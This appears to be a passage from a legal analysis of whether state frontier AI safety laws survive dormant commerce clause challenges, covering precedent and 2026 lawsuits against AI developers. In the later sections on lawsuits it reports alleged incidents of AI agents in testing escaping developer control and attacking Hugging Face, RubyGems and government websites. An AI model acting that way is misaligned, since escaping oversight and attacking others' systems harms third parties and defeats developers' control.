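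The act also failed Pike balancing. It could not reach foreign websites, and other New York laws already covered obscenity, child pornography and the luring of children. A state investigator who had spent more than 600 hours on online crime had investigated only two cases of the kind the act targeted, and the attorney general had prosecuted no one under it. Preska concluded that these small benefits did not justify making lawful publishers everywhere more cautious, including museums that post famous nudes.

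Finally, Preska held that the internet needed uniform rules. The Supreme Court had struck down an Arizona limit on the length of trains and an Illinois rule on truck mudguards, partly because other states had different rules. Preska wrote that a trucker could at least change mudguards at the state line or avoid Illinois, whereas an internet user had to obey the strictest state or keep quiet. Identical statutes in all fifty states would not have solved the problem, because what counted as "harmful to minors" depended on community standards, which differed between New York and North Carolina. The frontier AI laws do not have that particular defect, because a threshold of 10^26 operations means the same thing in every state.

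### Three appeals courts follow *Pataki*

In *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico and five other states, adopted all three of Preska's grounds against a similar New Mexico law. The state argued that the law covered only messages sent to one person whom the sender knew to be a minor. The court found no such limit in the text and said that a law that narrow would do too little good to justify its burden on commerce.

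Vermont lost in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (Walker, 2003). One plaintiff ran a sexual health website from Connecticut with about 25,000 visitors a month. Chief Judge John Walker reasoned that people in Connecticut who posted material for others in Connecticut had to assume that Vermonters might see it, so Vermont had projected its law onto the whole country. But he saw a weakness in the comparison with beer prices, because a beer sale in Massachusetts happens outside Connecticut, while a website is available in Vermont even if nobody there visits it. Vermont therefore had a stronger interest in out-of-state publishers than Connecticut had in out-of-state beer sales. Walker nonetheless predicted that courts would soon treat the internet as requiring a single national rule.

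In *PSINet v. Chapman* (Spencer, 2004), a divided panel struck down Virginia's law. Judge James Spencer compared the internet to the night sky, writing that a state cannot hide a constellation from its own citizens without affecting the view from other states. He conceded that technology might someday make such a law constitutional. Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented, arguing that websites could already screen out minors at little cost. The court's judges then voted four to one to rehear the case, but eight others had disqualified themselves, so the vote fell short of the required majority. Niemeyer complained that the panel's majority, two visiting trial judges, had settled the law for the whole circuit.

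These precedents are weaker than they look. In all three appeals, the court had already found a First Amendment violation and used the commerce clause as an additional ground. Only *Pataki* rested on the commerce clause alone, and it was a trial judge's preliminary ruling. All four decisions also depended on findings about the technology of the time. In *Dean*, for instance, Vermont did not dispute a finding that the tools for keeping minors off websites had hardly changed since 1997.

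### The argument from geolocation

Goldsmith and Sykes, then law professors at the University of Chicago, argued that courts should have asked how much it cost to screen visitors by age or location, not whether screening was possible. By early 1999, one age-checking company had issued about three million identification numbers, which some 46,000 websites accepted. New software could also estimate a visitor's location from their computer's network address, identifying the right country 90 to 98 percent of the time and the right state 80 to 95 percent of the time. They did not think such errors mattered much, just as drinking-age laws are not considered useless because teenagers sometimes buy beer with fake identification.

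Goldsmith and Sykes made an economic argument that treats online harm like pollution. Suppose that each sale by a company in Oregon does $5 of harm to people in New York. If New York charges the company up to $5 per sale, the country as a whole gains (leaving aside administrative costs), even though Oregonians may pay for it. A charge well above $5 could do more damage than it prevents. New York might still impose one because its residents suffer the harm and get few of the benefits. Goldsmith and Sykes concluded that extraterritorial laws are objectionable only when they are disproportionate. They made the same argument about inconsistent state rules, which companies already face in tax, securities and injury law.

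E-mail was a harder case than the web, because senders could not tell from an address where its owner lived. But state laws allowed junk e-mail if it met requirements such as accurate subject lines and headers and a way to unsubscribe, which senders could meet for all recipients. In *State v. Heckel* (2001), the Washington Supreme Court upheld that state's law, reasoning that a duty to be truthful does not burden legitimate commerce.

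Two decades later, Jack Goldsmith and fellow law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that the validity of a state internet law should generally depend on whether online services can practically determine which state a user is in. Services that can do this can apply each state's rules to its own residents or refuse to serve that state. After the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law, Goldsmith and Volokh wrote in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) that the decision supported their main arguments.

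At least one appeals court had already reasoned this way. Advocates for deaf people sued CNN under California law for not captioning the videos on its website. In *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), the Ninth Circuit rejected CNN's commerce clause defense because the company could add captions for California visitors and leave the site unchanged for everyone else.

*Dormant commerce clause constraints on social media regulation*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, objects that location tracking raises privacy problems. It also argues that no state should be able to interfere substantially with how residents of other states talk to each other. This second objection is strongest against social media laws, where a rule that protects a Texan's posts also affects what a reader in Ohio sees.

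### Recent rulings

Since 2025, challengers have fought state online laws mainly under the First Amendment, and no appeals court is known to have struck one down under the dormant commerce clause in that time. The most important decision, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), also concerned speech. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, and observed that the internet had changed greatly since the Court's early decisions about it.

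The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* treats *Paxton* as a sign that *Pataki* has lost its factual basis. It adds that AI companies already adapt their products to different countries' privacy and consumer laws. The essay's reading of *Paxton* is a reasonable prediction of how judges will think, but the case did not decide a commerce clause question, and checking a visitor's age is a different task from running a separate service for each state. The essay also says state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state, which is less certain for SB 53 because it lacks a scope clause.

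In another ruling from 2025, *Briskin v. Shopify*, the full Ninth Circuit considered whether a California court could hear a privacy suit against Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops. A Californian alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on his phone while he was buying clothes. Shopify argued that it treated all customers alike and had not singled out California. The court allowed the suit to proceed, partly because the company allegedly knew that his device was in the state. The decision did not address a state's power to legislate, but it weakens the argument that a company can avoid state law by operating identically everywhere.

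### How privacy laws avoided the problem

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives residents the right to see and delete the personal information that companies hold about them, and to stop its sale. The act covers many businesses based elsewhere, but it defines a consumer as a California resident and exempts commercial conduct that takes place wholly outside the state. No court is known to have struck it down under the dormant commerce clause. The act has still had national influence, partly through voluntary adoption. In 2019, for example, Microsoft announced that it would extend the act's main rights to all its US customers.

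California enacted the first data breach notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. After hackers steal customer records, a company sorts the victims by state of residence and sends each group the notice that its state requires, by that state's deadline. This practice is good evidence that companies can comply with dozens of different reporting rules. No court is known to have struck down one of these laws as a burden on interstate commerce, but companies have seldom challenged them, so the absence of such rulings is weak evidence of what a court would hold.

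California forbids recording certain calls unless everyone on the line consents. In *Ades v. Omni Hotels* (2014), Omni had recorded calls to its reservation lines at a call center in Nebraska. It argued that it could not reliably tell which callers were in California, so the state was in effect making it warn callers nationwide. A federal trial judge in California rejected the defense because the law applied only to calls with people in California, and a company's preference for a single national practice did not turn the law into a regulation of other states' calls.

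Judges have limited the reach of Illinois's biometric privacy law mainly by interpreting it narrowly. The 2008 act requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Illinois courts presume that a statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so, and they ask whether the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a photograph uploaded in Illinois, even though the man in it lived in Florida. The judge wanted more facts before deciding whether the act controlled conduct outside Illinois.

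Microsoft, however, won the biometric case closest to AI development, *Vance v. Microsoft* (2022). IBM had assembled about a million photographs to help researchers make facial recognition fairer, and Illinois residents whose faces were among them sued Microsoft for obtaining the collection without their consent. A federal judge in Washington State ruled for Microsoft because its employees and contractors had downloaded and examined the photographs outside Illinois. The same presumption against applying Illinois law outside the state could help Illinois defend SB 315, whose framework and reporting duties have no general clause tying them to the state. But a judge who applied the presumption strictly might find that most developers train and test their models elsewhere, which could leave little of those duties in effect.

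### Federal privacy statutes: floors and ceilings

How much room federal privacy law leaves states depends on how Congress wrote each statute. Some federal laws, such as the rules on medical records and the main law on banks' use of customer data, displace only weaker state rules. Others displace stricter state rules too. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does so for certain subjects, and the Ninth Circuit used it to block part of a California law that limited how financial companies share customers' information with their affiliates.

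Congress can bar states from regulating more strictly than federal law, even when a state's law has survived a commerce clause challenge. Washington's antispam law survived one in *Heckel*, but two years later Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaces state laws on commercial e-mail except where they prohibit falsity or deception. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit rejected claims under the Washington law because the plaintiff complained of imprecise sender names that did not actually deceive anyone.

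The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13, and it bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a group of children sued Google under several states' laws, alleging that it had tracked them on YouTube to target advertisements. A trial judge held that the federal act preempted their claims, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, because a state law that forbids the same conduct as the federal rule is not inconsistent with it. States can therefore add remedies under this kind of clause. The federal meat inspection act has a broader clause that bars state requirements that merely add to the federal ones, so a state may lose even a compatible rule under it.

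Companies have also argued that Congress's decision not to regulate can preempt state law. In 2016, the Federal Communications Commission adopted privacy rules for internet providers, and Congress canceled them the next year. Maine then required providers to get customers' consent before using or selling their browsing data. In *ACA Connects v. Frey* (2020), the industry argued that the cancellation expressed a federal policy against such rules. A federal judge in Maine disagreed because Congress had removed one agency's rules without telling states not to make their own. He also rejected an argument based on the commission's later decision to deregulate internet service. The companies dropped their suit in 2022.

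### One model for fifty states

Opponents of state AI laws say the geolocation argument fails for AI. In an article published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that even the richest developers cannot afford to train a model to two different standards, let alone fifty. They contrast AI with pork, because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest for other states. A small change in training can also alter a model's behavior for users everywhere.

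Frazier and Thierer are right that a second frontier model would be costly, but the three frontier laws do not require one. None of them prescribes training data or a model's answers. The argument is stronger against a state law that dictates how a model must behave, although developers could often comply by adding filters or instructions that apply only to users in that state. The contrast with pork is also weaker than it seems, because the producers in *Ross* made much the same complaint and lost.

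How far a developer can confine its compliance to one state varies from duty to duty.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to one state? | What stays company-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee (New York, Illinois) | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Incident reports | Mostly; each state office receives its own report by its own deadline | Detecting and investigating incidents |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Largely, if it depends on where the employee works | Shared channels for internal complaints |
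| Publishing a framework and transparency reports | On paper; the company could write a version for each state | The risk assessments these documents describe |
| Following the framework | No | Testing, security and internal use of models |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | Only the report and its cost | The records and practices the auditor examines |

Incident reports are much like breach notices, so the long experience with those notices helps the states. The duty to follow a framework is harder to limit to one state. A company cannot protect a model's weights from theft for Californians only, and testing a model for bioweapons risk on behalf of one state's users would make little sense. The harm also crosses borders. Someone in Nevada could use a model to prepare an attack on Los Angeles, so a California law that protected only people who use the model in California would miss much of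 the danger. Defenders of this duty therefore cannot rely on geolocation alone, as they could if the law concerned captions or browsing data.

The antispam laws are a better comparison. Senders could not sort recipients by state either, but they could meet every state's rules by being honest with everyone. A developer can likewise write one framework that satisfies all three states, because the ten topics are the same and no state forbids what another requires. Challengers can answer that the national market would then be obeying its strictest state, which is what Preska objected to, and that an honest subject line costs far less than a yearly audit.

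An online pricing case gives states some support for defending laws with national effects. In 2020, Kentucky investigated merchants on Amazon for charging too much for masks and hand sanitizer. Amazon let each merchant set only one national price, so a merchant who obeyed Kentucky had to charge less everywhere. In *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021), the Sixth Circuit lifted an injunction that had stopped the investigation, reasoning that the national effect came from how Amazon had designed its marketplace. A state could make the same argument about a developer that chooses to write a single framework for every state. The argument would be harder to make about training a single model, because developers hardly do that for convenience.

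A developer could still use geolocation to withdraw from a state, but only for models that it runs on its own computers. Once it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer control where people use the model, and Spencer's comparison to the night sky fits again. A developer could avoid New York's act by keeping its model out of the state entirely. SB 53 has no such exception, so its text would still cover a developer that blocked every user in California.

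## Do frontier AI laws control conduct outside the state?

SB 53 has no clause limiting its territorial scope, which gives challengers their best example of extraterritoriality. As written, it requires a company that trains a frontier model in Tennessee, tests it in Texas and has no staff or users in California to publish reports and tell California about incidents. By contrast, the state laws on pork, privacy and junk e-mail all depended on something that happened in the state, such as a sale or a phone call.

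### The challengers' best case

The frontier laws govern much conduct that occurs before any sale, and some that never leads to a sale. A large developer must write and follow a framework that covers the theft of unreleased models and the risks of models that only its own staff use. If its engineers in Tennessee skip a safety test that the company promised in its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if no outsider ever uses the model.

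A challenger would argue that SB 53 directly regulates out-of-state conduct, rather than affecting it as a side effect of regulating something local. On this view, SB 53 is more like the takeover law in *Edgar*, which applied to deals between people with no connection to Illinois, than like Proposition 12, which a farmer could avoid by selling elsewhere.

The American Innovators Network, a technology industry group, commissioned a memorandum from the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It argues that the strength of a state AI law depends on its "hook" in the state. States are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders, but a law that governs development elsewhere needs some other link. The memorandum considers a hypothetical North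 Dakota law vulnerable because it would regulate how companies anywhere develop AI, on the ground that the state has an interest in safe AI. An office or employees in a state may not be enough to justify regulating out-of-state work that has only minimal effects there.

The firm was writing for a group that wants such laws to fail, so its concessions carry some weight. It accepts that significant effects in the state may save a law that regulates conduct elsewhere, and that nobody yet knows where courts will draw the line. It also notes a hint in *Ross* that some disputes over a state's reach may fall under limits that follow from the equal standing of the states, which lawyers call the horizontal separation of powers, rather than under the dormant commerce clause. A challenger who loses under the dormant commerce clause could therefore still argue that the law exceeds those other limits.

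### What is left of the older rule

Appeals courts have continued to strike down some state laws for controlling conduct outside the state. The clearest example since *Ross* is a Minnesota law that prohibited excessive price increases on generic and off-patent drugs sold in the state. Manufacturers usually sold these drugs to wholesalers elsewhere, who resold them into Minnesota. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld an injunction against the law because it controlled the price of the out-of-state sale.

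In *Ellison*, Minnesota argued that after *Ross* the old price cases applied only to laws that discriminate against other states. The appeals court disagreed. As Arnold & Porter note, it wrote that "discrimination is not required" when a law controls the price of a wholly out-of-state transaction. The frontier AI laws set no prices, so *Ellison* does not apply to them directly. It still helps challengers because it shows that at least one appeals court thinks the ban on extraterritorial regulation can cover laws that do not discriminate against other states.

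In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the full Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that gave artists 5 percent of the price when someone resold their work. The law applied if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there, and the court struck down only the rule for out-of-state sales. It gave the hypothetical example of a Californian with an apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. California would require a royalty even though the sculpture, the artist and the buyer had never been to California. The decision suggests that a company's home state cannot regulate everything the company does elsewhere.

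The Ninth Circuit viewed a home state's power more broadly in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). California bars owners of its licensed card rooms from holding more than a small stake in any casino, even in another state, that offers games illegal in California. Card room owners who wanted to invest in such casinos sued and lost. The court reasoned that California was regulating its own licensees, whereas Illinois in *Edgar* had regulated people outside the state. It also reasoned that California's interest in who runs its gambling businesses extended to what else those people owned.

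The most difficult precedent for Illinois is *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in Illinois. Indiana had required makers of vaping liquid sold in the state to follow detailed rules for their factories, including rules on sinks, cleaning products and contracts with security firms. The court held that Indiana could not impose these rules on factories in other states, but could protect its residents by regulating the liquid itself and its packaging.

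A challenger would compare Indiana's factory rules with the Illinois audit, which covers a developer's internal controls wherever they are. But *Legato* is hard to reconcile with *Ross*. Like Proposition 12, Indiana's rules governed how companies made products they wanted to sell in the state. If California may ban the sale of pork because of the size of a pigpen in Iowa, it is not obvious why Indiana may not ban the sale of vaping liquid because of the sinks in an out-of-state factory. The Seventh Circuit could answer that Indiana regulated the manufacturer as well as the sale. Until the court revisits the question, challengers in Illinois have a favorable precedent that challengers in California lack.

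### Frazier's argument from constitutional structure

Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who argued alongside Adam Thierer that developers cannot train a separate model for each state, makes a broader constitutional argument in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. He argues that no state may project its laws into another, however good its motives. He bases this rule on the Constitution's structure and several of its clauses, including the three that Kavanaugh named in *Ross*. He argues that when a state changes how a developer trains its model, it also changes the product for people in other states, who never elected that state's legislators.

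Frazier argues that Congress's inaction does not expand any state's power, because Congress may choose to leave a subject alone. He accuses state legislators of a "savior complex" and quotes the sponsor of New York's act, who said it would protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world." He reads this as an admission that New York was trying to regulate beyond its borders.

The quotation is weaker evidence than that. A state that arrests a counterfeiter also protects people in other states, and nobody thinks this makes the arrest unconstitutional. The relevant question is whose conduct the statute governs. New York's final text applies only to models with a link to the state and does not tell anyone how to train them. The argument about voters is also too broad, because out-of-state companies never have a vote in the states where they sell. Frazier acknowledges that courts and scholars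 disagree about both the source of the rule and its limits.

*The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), a policy analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that the Constitution forbids state laws that obstruct the national interest rather than merely burden it. Under this proposal, a law obstructs the national interest if it closes off access to a national market, fragments a subject that needs a single national rule, or hinders federal policy. Frazier argues that judges have applied all these ideas for a century without giving them a common name.

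His main authority is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington State refused him a certificate because it thought travelers between the cities already had enough transportation. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that its primary purpose was "the prohibition of competition" rather than safety or conservation of the highways. The law determined who could use the roads rather than how they used them. It let the state decide whether interstate service was adequate, which is a federal question, and it defeated Congress's purpose in helping to pay for the highways.

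*Ross* could be read to narrow *Buck*, which is also a commerce clause case. Frazier answers that *Ross* cast doubt only on weighing moral preferences against economic costs, and did not affect the principles of market access and national uniformity. This is a fair reading of *Ross*, but the frontier AI laws still fall outside *Buck*. New York and Illinois require developers to file a statement before they operate there, but neither law lets an official turn a developer away because the state already has enough AI companies. There is also no federal program like the highway funding in *Buck*, since Congress has no statute on the safety of frontier models.

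The need for a single national rule is the most plausible part of the obstruction doctrine when applied to AI, because one framework has to serve everyone. That argument would be more persuasive if the three states had imposed conflicting requirements. No court is known to have adopted the doctrine by name, and Frazier presents it as a starting point for debate. A trial judge could not use the doctrine to reach a result that *Ross* rules out.

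### The defenders' answer

Defenders of these laws can rely on three kinds of connection between a developer and the state. The simplest is a sale. New York can require a company that offers a model to New Yorkers to explain how it tested the model, even if the testing took place in Tennessee, much as California can require that pork sold there come from pigs given enough room, even if they were raised in Iowa. *Ross* makes this a strong argument, and it applies to every developer with a widely available product.

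A developer's offices also connect it to a state. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the people who write and approve their frameworks are mostly there. *Flynt* supports California's power over them. *Sam Francis* weighs against state power over conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere, but that does not describe a decision executives make in San Francisco about a data center in Texas.

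Harm in the state is the most important connection for catastrophic risk, and the least settled. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court allowed Michigan to prosecute a Chicago man for defrauding the state, although he had done much of it outside Michigan. Justice Holmes wrote that a state may punish acts done elsewhere if they were intended to cause harm within the state and did so. A careless developer intends no harm and may not have caused any yet. Defenders would reply that a safety law is meant to prevent deaths, and that publication and reporting duties are milder than prison. But a risk that falls equally on all fifty states does not give any one of them a special connection to the developer, and if such a risk were enough, every state could regulate every laboratory in the country.

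The states also have a good reply to the claim that they control how companies test and train. A state can take account of conduct elsewhere without regulating it. In *VIZIO v. Klee* (2018), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, let Connecticut charge television makers for recycling according to their share of national sales. The frontier laws similarly use a company's total revenue and computing operations to determine whether it is covered. They also let developers choose their own tests and thresholds, whereas Indiana's law specified the sinks that manufacturers had to use.

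This reply works better for the duty to publish a framework than for the duty to follow it. A company that breaks a published promise has misled people in every state where they rely on it, and states have long punished false statements to their residents. But the frontier laws penalize the broken promise itself, whether or not anyone in the state relied on it. That difference is small for a company with customers in the state but matters a great deal for a company with none.

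### Three developers under three laws

Suppose three companies all count as large frontier developers. The San Francisco company has its offices there and sells everywhere. The Tennessee company trains its models in Tennessee and sells them only in New York. The Texas company uses its model only for its own internal research and has no staff, computers or customers in any of the three regulating states. In the table, a duty is "safe" if the state would probably defeat an extraterritoriality objection. All the entries are predictions.

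| Developer | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco company, sells everywhere | All duties safe | Filing, fee, publication and incident reports safe; following the framework probably safe | Same as New York; the audit is open to attack under *Legato* |
| Tennessee company, sells only in New York | The text applies, but no duty is safe | Filing, fee, publication and incident reports safe for models sold there; following the framework in Tennessee probably safe | Filing duty does not apply; the text of the other duties does, but none is safe |
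| Texas company, internal use only | The text applies, but no duty is safe | The act does not apply | Filing duty does not apply; the text of the other duties does, but none is safe |

The San Francisco company has a weak objection to California's law. It could argue from *Sam Francis* that the state may not supervise its data centers in Texas, but it makes the relevant decisions and sells the resulting models in California. Its sales in New York and Illinois are enough to support those states' filing, publication and incident-reporting requirements. Its strongest objection is to the Illinois audit, because an auditor hired under Illinois law would be examining records and practices in California.

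New York has a good case against the Tennessee company for the models it sells to New Yorkers. But the scope clause applies to models, not companies. If the company builds a more powerful model and runs it only in Tennessee, that model is not developed, deployed or operating in New York. On a natural reading, the act would not apply to it, and New York would receive no summary of the risks of the company's internal use of the model. The clause makes the act easier to defend in court, but it also excludes some of the models that worry safety researchers most.

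To defend applying SB 53 to the Texas company, California could not rely on a sale or an office in the state. Its best argument would be that an internal model can still do damage outside the laboratory, as happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and attacked another company. But the Texas company's model has done nothing to Californians, and the company looks much like the people in *Edgar* who had no connection to Illinois.

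A court would probably avoid deciding the constitutional question. California courts, like those in Illinois, presume that a state statute does not apply outside the state. The California Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a dispute over overtime pay for work done in other states, and a judge could use it to read a territorial limit into SB 53. California would also have to show that its courts have jurisdiction over a company with no dealings in the state. Either issue could end the case before a judge reached the dormant commerce clause.

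Even if the Texas company won on constitutional grounds, the court would probably not strike down the whole act. SB 53 is plainly valid as applied to some companies, including the San Francisco one, which makes a facial challenge difficult. The court would more likely do what it did in *Sam Francis*, and stop the law from applying in other states while leaving it in force in California. Such a ruling would do little for the largest developers.

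### xAI against Colorado

Elon Musk's xAI has raised the extraterritoriality objection in court against a different sort of AI law. Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $20,000. The legislature had delayed the law until June 30, 2026, and xAI sued in federal court in Denver on April 9 to block the law.

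Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) describes the four claims in xAI's lawsuit. Under the commerce clause, xAI argued that Colorado was regulating development and deployment that took place entirely outside the state. It pointed out that it was a Nevada company with headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and no offices in Colorado. xAI also argued that Colorado was controlling the speech of its chatbot, Grok, and forcing the company to make disclosures; that the law's key terms were too vague; and that the law violated equal protection because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

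xAI's lack of an office in Colorado would not have been enough for it to win. Colorado's act defined a developer as someone doing business in the state and protected residents from unfair decisions about their lives, which gave it a clearer local link than SB 53 has. But xAI also alleged that compliance would require changes to Grok's training and answers, which the frontier laws do not require. xAI could not easily make the same complaint about out-of-state regulation against SB 53, because it has an office in Palo Alto, California.

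On April 24, the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side, but it did not adopt the extraterritoriality claim. The Justice Department (2026) alleged only that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits discrimination by the states. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the government argued that Colorado compelled discrimination, because a developer who is liable for unintended differences between groups must adjust its system's outputs by race or sex to avoid those differences. The government also argued that Colorado authorized discrimination by exempting systems whose sole purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

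Cooper and colleagues observe that the government did not mention effects on other states in its complaint. The omission is surprising because President Trump had ordered the department four months earlier to challenge state AI laws on grounds that included the commerce clause. The government's equal protection theory would be almost useless against the frontier laws, which do not concern discrimination between groups of people.

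The parties soon agreed that xAI would not seek a preliminary injunction until Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had finished writing rules under the act, and that Weiser would not enforce the act against xAI until the court had decided that request. Colorado then replaced the act with a new law, SB 26-189. Unless the new law harms the challenger in the same way, replacing a law usually makes a challenge to the old one moot, leaving the court no live dispute to decide. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on xAI's extraterritoriality claim or on the government's complaint. The case therefore shows an argument that a developer might make against a frontier law, but not whether it would work.

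### Lawsuits to restrain development

States also have general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (conditions that endanger or seriously inconvenience the public). In 2026, two attorneys general and a group of nonprofits used these laws to seek court orders against AI developers. Such orders could go much further than SB 53 because they could stop a developer's work. The three lawsuits differ in how broad an order the plaintiffs seek and how closely the developer's conduct is tied to the state.

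California has the easiest case to defend against an extraterritoriality objection. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco, where the company is based. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a July 2026 attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face over about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

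The complaint's title lists the remedies the state wants, including abatement, which would remove the nuisance, and an injunction, which would restrain OpenAI's future conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the injunction would require the company to stop risky activities with its models. The article also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which punish a violation and do not compensate victims. The state objects to testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and to misleading the public about that testing. It does not object to AI development as such, and the complaint describes the benefits AI could bring if companies develop it safely.

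An order requiring a San Francisco company to secure its tests would be ordinary regulation of a local business, even if the victims were elsewhere. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, but the company's public response did not dispute California's authority.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had asked the same court for far more. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to the blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful under California's unfair competition law: AI systems improving themselves, developing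 artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also allege a public nuisance.

A California judge who granted this request would in effect set policy for the whole country, as Frazier fears. But most of the defendants are based in California, which weakens the extraterritoriality objection. A state that shuts down a dangerous factory is not regulating the factory's customers in other states, though they lose the product too. The objection would be stronger if the order covered laboratories outside California. In *Sullivan*, the California Supreme Court refused to apply the same unfair competition law to overtime work in other states, even though the employer had its headquarters in California.

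Florida has the hardest case because it wants to restrain a California company's work. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, and the relief he requested was mostly local. He sought to stop unfair practices "in the State of Florida," end a public nuisance and hold Altman personally liable. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy organization EPIC, adds that the state wanted to bar OpenAI from using minors' data without notice and parental consent, and from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

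In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge found no federal jurisdiction and did not decide whether Florida's claims were valid.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked for much broader relief in a motion for a temporary injunction, Florida's version of a preliminary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The motion's phrase is "third-party approved safety guardrails," according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Florida is therefore asking for a halt that OpenAI could end by getting outside approval.

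Several other requests in the motion concern ChatGPT's users. Florida wants OpenAI to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, and to stop misrepresenting the product's safety, reliability and accuracy. It also objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to the way it prolongs conversations to keep users engaged. Florida can defend most of these requests as ordinary consumer protection. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) that the attorney general has broad standing under the state's consumer protection statutes, and he compared the case to state lawsuits against social media companies.

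Florida's request to restrain development is different because OpenAI builds its models outside the state. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company in order to change what it lawfully does in other states. That case concerned a large damages award, not an injunction, but the principle fits. Florida would have to show that the development itself threatens Floridians. It cites the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. These incidents are better evidence of danger across state lines than legislatures usually have when they pass safety laws, but weaker evidence of a particular danger to Florida.

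Uthmeier responds by pointing out that Altman and other AI leaders had called for a slowdown. He argues in the motion that the defendants therefore "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This might help Florida show that an injunction would cause OpenAI little hardship, but it cannot enlarge Florida's territorial authority, because a company that supports a national slowdown has not agreed to let a single state impose one.

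Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, which makes an urgent order harder to justify. A judge could avoid most of the constitutional difficulty by forbidding OpenAI to offer new models in Florida until a third party has approved their safeguards. OpenAI could then meet Florida's terms or stay out of the state, as a pork producer can in California. But such an order would not prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

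## Do frontier AI laws discriminate against or overburden interstate commerce?

A state law that applies only within the state's territory can still violate the dormant commerce clause if it favors local businesses or burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state's residents. The claim that frontier AI laws discriminate against interstate commerce is weak. The claim that they burden it excessively is stronger, but it depends on the laws' costs, which nobody has measured, and their benefits, which can't be measured directly.

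### Few companies, most of them Californian

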